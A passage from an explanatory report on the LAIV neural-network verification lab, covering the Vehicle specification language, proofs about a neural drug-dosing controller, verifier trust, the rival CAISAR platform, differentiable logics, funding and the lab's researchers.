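C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

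where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the blood volume. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The property ψ requires the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose to be at most C_safe. For a given patient, the peak is a fixed multiple of the dose, so Marabou has only a linear condition to check.

Rocq handles the exponentials and the passage of time. The doses have to be far enough apart for each to peak before the next, so the drug already in the blood can only decline when a new dose arrives. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The total stays below the limit, and induction extends the result to any number of doses. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines. Komendantskaya and her co-authors believe it is the first proof of this kind in a general-purpose prover for a continuous system with a neural controller.

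The result is more about the method than about medicine. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it doses. The safety property excludes overdoses but does not require effective treatment, so a controller that gave almost no drug could also satisfy it. They had to alter the property because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. In the altered version, a patient within 1% of the limit must receive a dose below a tiny threshold, which they count as zero.

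### What the prover has to trust

The theorem prover accepts ψ(N) as an assumption without checking Marabou's result, so a mistake in Marabou or Vehicle could make a false theorem look proved. Komendantskaya and her co-authors acknowledge this but consider the risk from Vehicle's translation low because the language is deliberately small.

The risk from verifiers also arises in practice. In *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), Alberti, Bobot and colleagues ran several verifiers on ACAS Xu, a standard set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou verified one property, but its Python interface reported a counterexample to it. Alberti and colleagues suspected rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a more general problem with rounding. Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded ones, so the guarantee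 may not hold for it.

Users need to trust a verifier less if it supplies evidence for its answers. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. When Marabou finds none, it can produce a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The first such checker was written in C++ and also used rounded arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and is written in the Imandra prover, so that the checker can be verified too. The work was partly funded by Imandra and the AISEC project.

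At that point they had verified only some of the underlying linear algebra. By the time of *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), the checker was called Imarabou and had a verified core. It was still unclear whether the entire implementation could be verified, and exact arithmetic makes checking slower. Imarabou can catch errors by Marabou but not errors in Vehicle's translation, and in 2026 connecting it to Vehicle was still future work.

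### The rival language

Vehicle's closest competitor is CAISAR, from CEA, the French atomic energy commission. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) presented it in *CAISAR* as a single entry point to many verification tools. Users write specifications in WhyML, the language of Why3, an established program verification platform.

CAISAR's main strength is its range. By 2025 it could send one specification to nine tools, including winners of the field's annual competition, whereas all the Vehicle proofs described above rely on Marabou. It also covers support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and its developers report industrial use. Vehicle has a richer type system, can train networks from the specification and can export results to four theorem provers. Komendantskaya and her co-authors note that CAISAR cannot export results to theorem provers, which makes it unsuitable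 for proofs like the one about the car.

The two teams and researchers from other groups wrote the January 2025 paper together. In it, Cordeiro and colleagues credited only Vehicle with addressing the "embedding gap", the difference between meaningful quantities, such as a distance in feet, and the rescaled numbers a network receives. But later in 2025, Alberti and colleagues showed how CAISAR can build the rescaling into the network file, so that users can write the ACAS Xu properties in their original units.

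The same technique lets CAISAR combine several networks into one that ordinary verifiers can read, but the added operations slow verification. With the rescaling built in, the verifier PyRAT timed out on most of the ACAS Xu properties. When Alberti and colleagues asked whether two networks always give nearly the same output, every verifier they tried timed out.

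## Who has worked in the lab, and where has its work moved?

The lab's first grant for neural networks, in November 2019, lasted five months. A year-long one followed in April 2020, and one large enough to pay for a team that September. Komendantskaya lists these research projects:

| Project | Funder | Period | Held with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Networks with Security Contracts | National Cyber Security Centre | Nov 2019 – Mar 2020 | David Aspinall |
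| Continuous Verification of Neural Networks | VeTSS | Apr 2020 – Mar 2021 | David Aspinall |
| AISEC | EPSRC | Sep 2020 – May 2025 | David Aspinall, Robert Atkey, Verena Rieser, Burkhard Schafer |
| Neural Network Verification: in search of the missing spec | VeTSS | Apr 2021 – Apr 2022 | Guy Katz |
| Predicate Quantitative Logics for Safe Machine Learning | ARIA | Sep 2024 – Aug 2026 | Robert Atkey |

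VeTSS is a British research institute for verified software, and ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Aspinall works on software security at the University of Edinburgh. Katz, one of Reluplex's creators, is at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

The small VeTSS grants brought in people who stayed. Wen Kokke and Daniel Kienitz were the named researchers on the 2020 project, and Warrick Macmillan and Natalia Ślusarz were those on the 2021 project. Ślusarz worked on it part-time from October 2021, looking in other fields for methods that could help with the poorly defined meaning of neural networks.

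AISEC was worth about £3 million, which the partners shared. EPSRC funded it through a call that also supported projects on AI in the home, AI assistants and the protection of neural networks, according to EnnCore's *Security for all in an AI enabled society*. The University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* page lists two awards totalling about £838,000. It gives an end date of August 2023, while another University of Edinburgh record gives December 2024 and Komendantskaya's list gives May 2025 for the whole project. AISEC therefore probably began as a three-year project and received extensions.

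### Who belonged to what

LAIV is a research group, and AISEC was a project it led. Three other groups took part in AISEC: Heriot-Watt's language-processing lab, Edinburgh's security and privacy group, and Strathclyde's Mathematically Structured Programming group. Many people on the AISEC team therefore did not clearly belong to LAIV. Conversely, Kienitz worked with the AISEC team without official funding from the grant, and Ślusarz dates her LAIV membership to September 2020, when she was still an undergraduate.

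Under the project's plan, a lawyer or security expert would state what an AI system must do, and engineers would express this as types that solvers could check against the program. The team chose self-driving vehicles and chatbots as test areas.

Matthew Daggitt did much of the work on Vehicle. He came to Heriot-Watt after a Cambridge PhD on the mathematics of network routing, and had been in charge of Agda's standard library since 2017, according to AISEC. This background suited Vehicle, whose first version exported its results to Agda. Kokke, a programming-languages researcher at Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt, specialised in session types, which describe the messages that programs may exchange. Atkey, at Strathclyde, also worked on type systems. Kokke, Atkey and Luca Arnaboldi all co-wrote the main Vehicle papers. Arnaboldi, an Edinburgh researcher, had done his doctorate at Newcastle on detecting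 intrusions into small connected devices.

Rob Stewart helped write the lab's July 2019 paper and later worked with Ślusarz on logics for training networks. Kathrin Stark contributed to those logics and to the verified proof checker in Imandra.

The language researchers included Oliver Lemon, Tanvi Dinkar and Rieser, who led Heriot-Watt's language-processing group. Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory, led the legal side at Edinburgh and co-wrote a paper on a legal support system for designers of AI vehicles. Ronny Bogani, an Edinburgh PhD student and former US trial lawyer, studied how the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child could provide common rules for children's dealings with AI. In 2023, Bogani, Arnaboldi and others proposed "ethical artificial intelligence sustainability impact statements".

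These papers address law and ethics directly, while the main Vehicle proofs start from engineering requirements such as keeping a car on the road. Turning a legal policy into a formal property seems to be the least developed part of AISEC's plan.

### From dissertation to doctorate

The lab opened to support student projects, and several of its PhD students had first written a dissertation under Komendantskaya. Kienitz won Heriot-Watt's prize for the best MSc dissertation in 2019 and received a doctoral scholarship. Rémi Desmartin did the same in 2021. Marco Casadio also moved from an MSc to a PhD that year, and Ślusarz went directly from a BSc to a PhD.

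Alasdair Hill, who began his PhD before the lab was founded, continued the work on proving AI plans correct in Agda. For example, driving a truck from A to B requires the truck to be at A, and afterwards the truck is at B and no longer at A. In Hill's logic, conditions like these make up the plan's type. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) contains a proof, checked in Agda, that this logic is sound for the standard model of planning. It also presents a library that automatically turns planners' output into Agda proofs.

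Planners use restricted languages because richer ones would make the search for a plan too slow or impossible to automate. In *Actions You Can Handle*, Hill, Komendantskaya and Daggitt (2021) avoided this restriction by moving the finished plan into Agda, where users can state more general properties. In *Planning problems as types, plans as programs*, Hill (2023) extended the approach to several systems for checking plans and added richer constraints.

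Kienitz asked why some data are harder to learn from than others. An image with 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, but pictures of one kind of object usually vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of these ways is the data's intrinsic dimensionality. The regions that different classes occupy can also wind around one another, which Kienitz calls entanglement. In *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning* (2022), Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones measured how both properties affect the number of training examples a network needs. They used artificial and real images and found that the two effects depend on each other, but that entanglement generally matters more. Kienitz completed a thesis on the geometry of data in 2024.

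### Can verification work for language?

Casadio's early work on robustness dealt with images, where a small change is easier to define than it is for sentences. A language system converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so a verifier can check every point within a distance ε of that list, but this region may contain no other sentence. Similar questions such as "Are you a robot?" and "Am I talking to a machine?" might also be far apart, in which case a proof about one would not cover the other.

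In the April 2024 talk *Mind Your Language*, Komendantskaya, Casadio and Dinkar mentioned proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. This is the clearest example of how AISEC turns a policy into a property to verify, since in practice a verifier would have to cover the many ways a user could ask.

The speakers reported major pitfalls, ways to reduce their effects and some positive results, so their answer was a qualified yes. Casadio and colleagues had developed ANTONIO, a method for generating test data for language verification, in 2023. Their long article on certifying the robustness of language systems appeared in February 2026, with Katz, Rieser and Lemon among its nine authors. Casadio's 2025 thesis is titled *Formal And Geometric Foundations For Deep Learning Under Safety Constraints*. According to Heriot-Watt University, Casadio also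 worked with Aspinall on verifying networks that detect intruders.

### Turning logic into a penalty

Ślusarz studied "differentiable logics", which turn logical formulas into penalties like those in Casadio's robustness training. Researchers had proposed several such logics with differing levels of precision, which made them hard to compare. *LDL* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes a common language for defining them. The language covers vectors and networks as well as ordinary logical statements, and users get a particular logic by choosing how to interpret the symbols.

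Affeldt, Bruni, Ślusarz and colleagues then checked the mathematics in Coq (*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, 2024). They replaced incorrect proofs in the literature, supplied missing ones, and revised the definitions of some logics to make them easier to verify. A sequel, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), involved formalising L'Hôpital's rule, a standard result in calculus.

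The word "and" illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a network must satisfy two conditions, with penalties of 1 and 3. One option is to take the larger penalty, 3, but then training receives no signal about the other condition, because a small change to the 1 doesn't affect the result. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation can simultaneously respond to improvements in both conditions, give the same result however one groups three or more conditions, and leave "A and A" equal to A.

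Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, gave up the last of these. They combine penalties a and b as

(1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ),

where a larger p brings the result closer to the maximum. With p = 1, penalties of 1 and 3 give about 3.13. Training now receives a signal from both conditions, with about 88% of it from the larger penalty and 12% from the smaller. In exchange, combining a penalty a with itself gives a + (log 2)/p instead of a.

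Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with this logic and six others, then checked them with Marabou through Vehicle. For a constraint against confusing clothing with footwear, they verified 97.4% of test cases with the new logic and 31.0% with the best of the others. Keeping the exact class throughout the ε-ball was harder. The new logic reached 46.0% (±23.2 points) on handwritten digits, and no other logic exceeded 10.4% on digits or clothes.

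"For every" raises a further problem. Robustness depends on this quantifier, yet most results on these logics cover only formulas without quantifiers. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a proposal by Matteo Capucci to interpret them as p-means, a kind of adjustable average:

Mₚ = (average of penaltyᵖ)^(1/p).

If four equally likely inputs have penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the result with p = 1 is 0.25, so the average mostly hides the one violation. With p = 10 the result is about 0.87, and it approaches the maximum of 1 as p grows. Every input with a non-zero penalty still contributes to training. Proving facts about these averages in a theorem prover requires real analysis and probability. Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues began to address this in *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (2026).

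This became the subject of the ARIA project, which Komendantskaya and Atkey lead. The other researchers are Capucci and Radu Mardare. The project is part of ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which aims to have AI agents model and verify critical systems. The programme's theory teams develop languages for describing the world, a controller, and the evidence that the two are safe together. Vehicle splits its proofs in a similar way. Another team in the programme came from the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), which is easy to confuse with LAIV.

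Komendantskaya gives the project's end date as 31 August 2026. ARIA's undated page still lists it as active, so it is unclear whether the funding continued.

### Drones, provers and an oil company

Other students worked more closely with applications or industry. Imandra, the company that develops the prover of the same name, funded Desmartin's doctoral research from 2022 to 2025, with Grant Passmore as industrial lead. Desmartin asked whether a theorem prover could verify properties that relate more closely to the meaning of the data than robustness does, and whether verifiers could supply evidence that others could check. Work on the second question produced the verified core of the Imandra proof checker.

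Colin Kessler worked on a gliding drone inspired by the winged seed of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, a tropical climbing plant. A network adjusts the drone's pitch to follow a straight line. One safety rule is that if the drone is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the network must make it pitch up. Slides from Maynooth University (2026) compare three versions of the network under attacks that search for violations. Ordinary training gave a score of 0%, while training with two differentiable logics gave 95.31% and 92.19% but more than tripled the network's prediction error in both cases. The attacks can miss violations, so these scores do not prove that the rule always holds.

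Ben Coke studied the verification of networks in engineering. The oilfield technology company SLB, formerly Schlumberger, sponsored the studentship, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and included an internship at the company. The main result of this research is hard to establish. EasyChair lists Coke as an author of the Vehicle tutorial. Heriot-Watt University lists completed theses up to 2025 for Hill, Kienitz and Casadio, but none for Coke, Kessler, Desmartin or Ślusarz. Ślusarz's CV, which mentions a conference in 2026, still describes the PhD as in progress.

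### Southampton, Perth and the doctoral centre

Komendantskaya had a post at Southampton by 22 April 2024, when the announcement of the *Mind Your Language* talk described her as a professor at both Southampton and Heriot-Watt. It is unclear when she started. She kept the Heriot-Watt post, and the August 2026 Vehicle paper lists both affiliations. Her Southampton profile is out of date, since it still describes AISEC as a current project.

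The research spread to Southampton while continuing in Edinburgh. In 2024 and 2025, Ślusarz helped run a reading group on quantitative logic at Southampton, partly online, while still a Heriot-Watt student. Recruiting from dissertations also continued at Southampton. Josh Smart won a best BSc dissertation prize in August 2025 for connecting Vehicle to Rocq, and a year later co-authored the paper that presented Vehicle's links to four provers.

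Alistair Sirman, who led the study of antibiotic dosing, is a PhD student at Southampton and works with SLB's Cambridge laboratory. The second SLB studentship on Komendantskaya's list probably funds Sirman. It runs from 2026 to 2031 and concerns training models to satisfy logical constraints. In March 2026, Komendantskaya advertised another Southampton PhD, *PhD position in verification of neuro-cyber-physical systems*, with four years of funding to develop Vehicle further.

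By August 2026, Daggitt had moved to the University of Western Australia in Perth, and continues to develop Vehicle and invite PhD applications there. Daggitt had also worked at Curtin University at some point after the Cambridge PhD.

The lab's closest partners outside Britain were in Copenhagen, Jerusalem and Karlsruhe. Alessandro Bruni, at the IT University of Copenhagen, worked on the Coq proofs about differentiable logics and has a Carlsberg Foundation grant to work on verified mathematics for safe AI. Ślusarz did an internship there through AISEC. The project also supported two internships for Omri Isac, who worked on the proof checker with Katz's group in Jerusalem. Samuel Teuber of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who had earlier combined proofs about networks and physical systems by hand, joined Komendantskaya, Passmore and others on the 2026 Vehicle paper.

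Verification is now a regular part of doctoral training in Edinburgh. Heriot-Watt and the University of Edinburgh jointly run the Centre for Doctoral Training in Dependable and Deployable AI for Robotics (D2AIR). Its directors are Ron Petrick, who co-supervised Hill's thesis, and Ram Ramamoorthy. Komendantskaya is a co-investigator and leads the training in verification. The grant runs from July 2024 to December 2032 and is meant to fund 88 PhD students on four-year courses, most of whom will not be members of LAIV. By September 2024, AISEC reported that PhD students were learning with Vehicle, five years after the lab had started planning exercises in Python and Z3.
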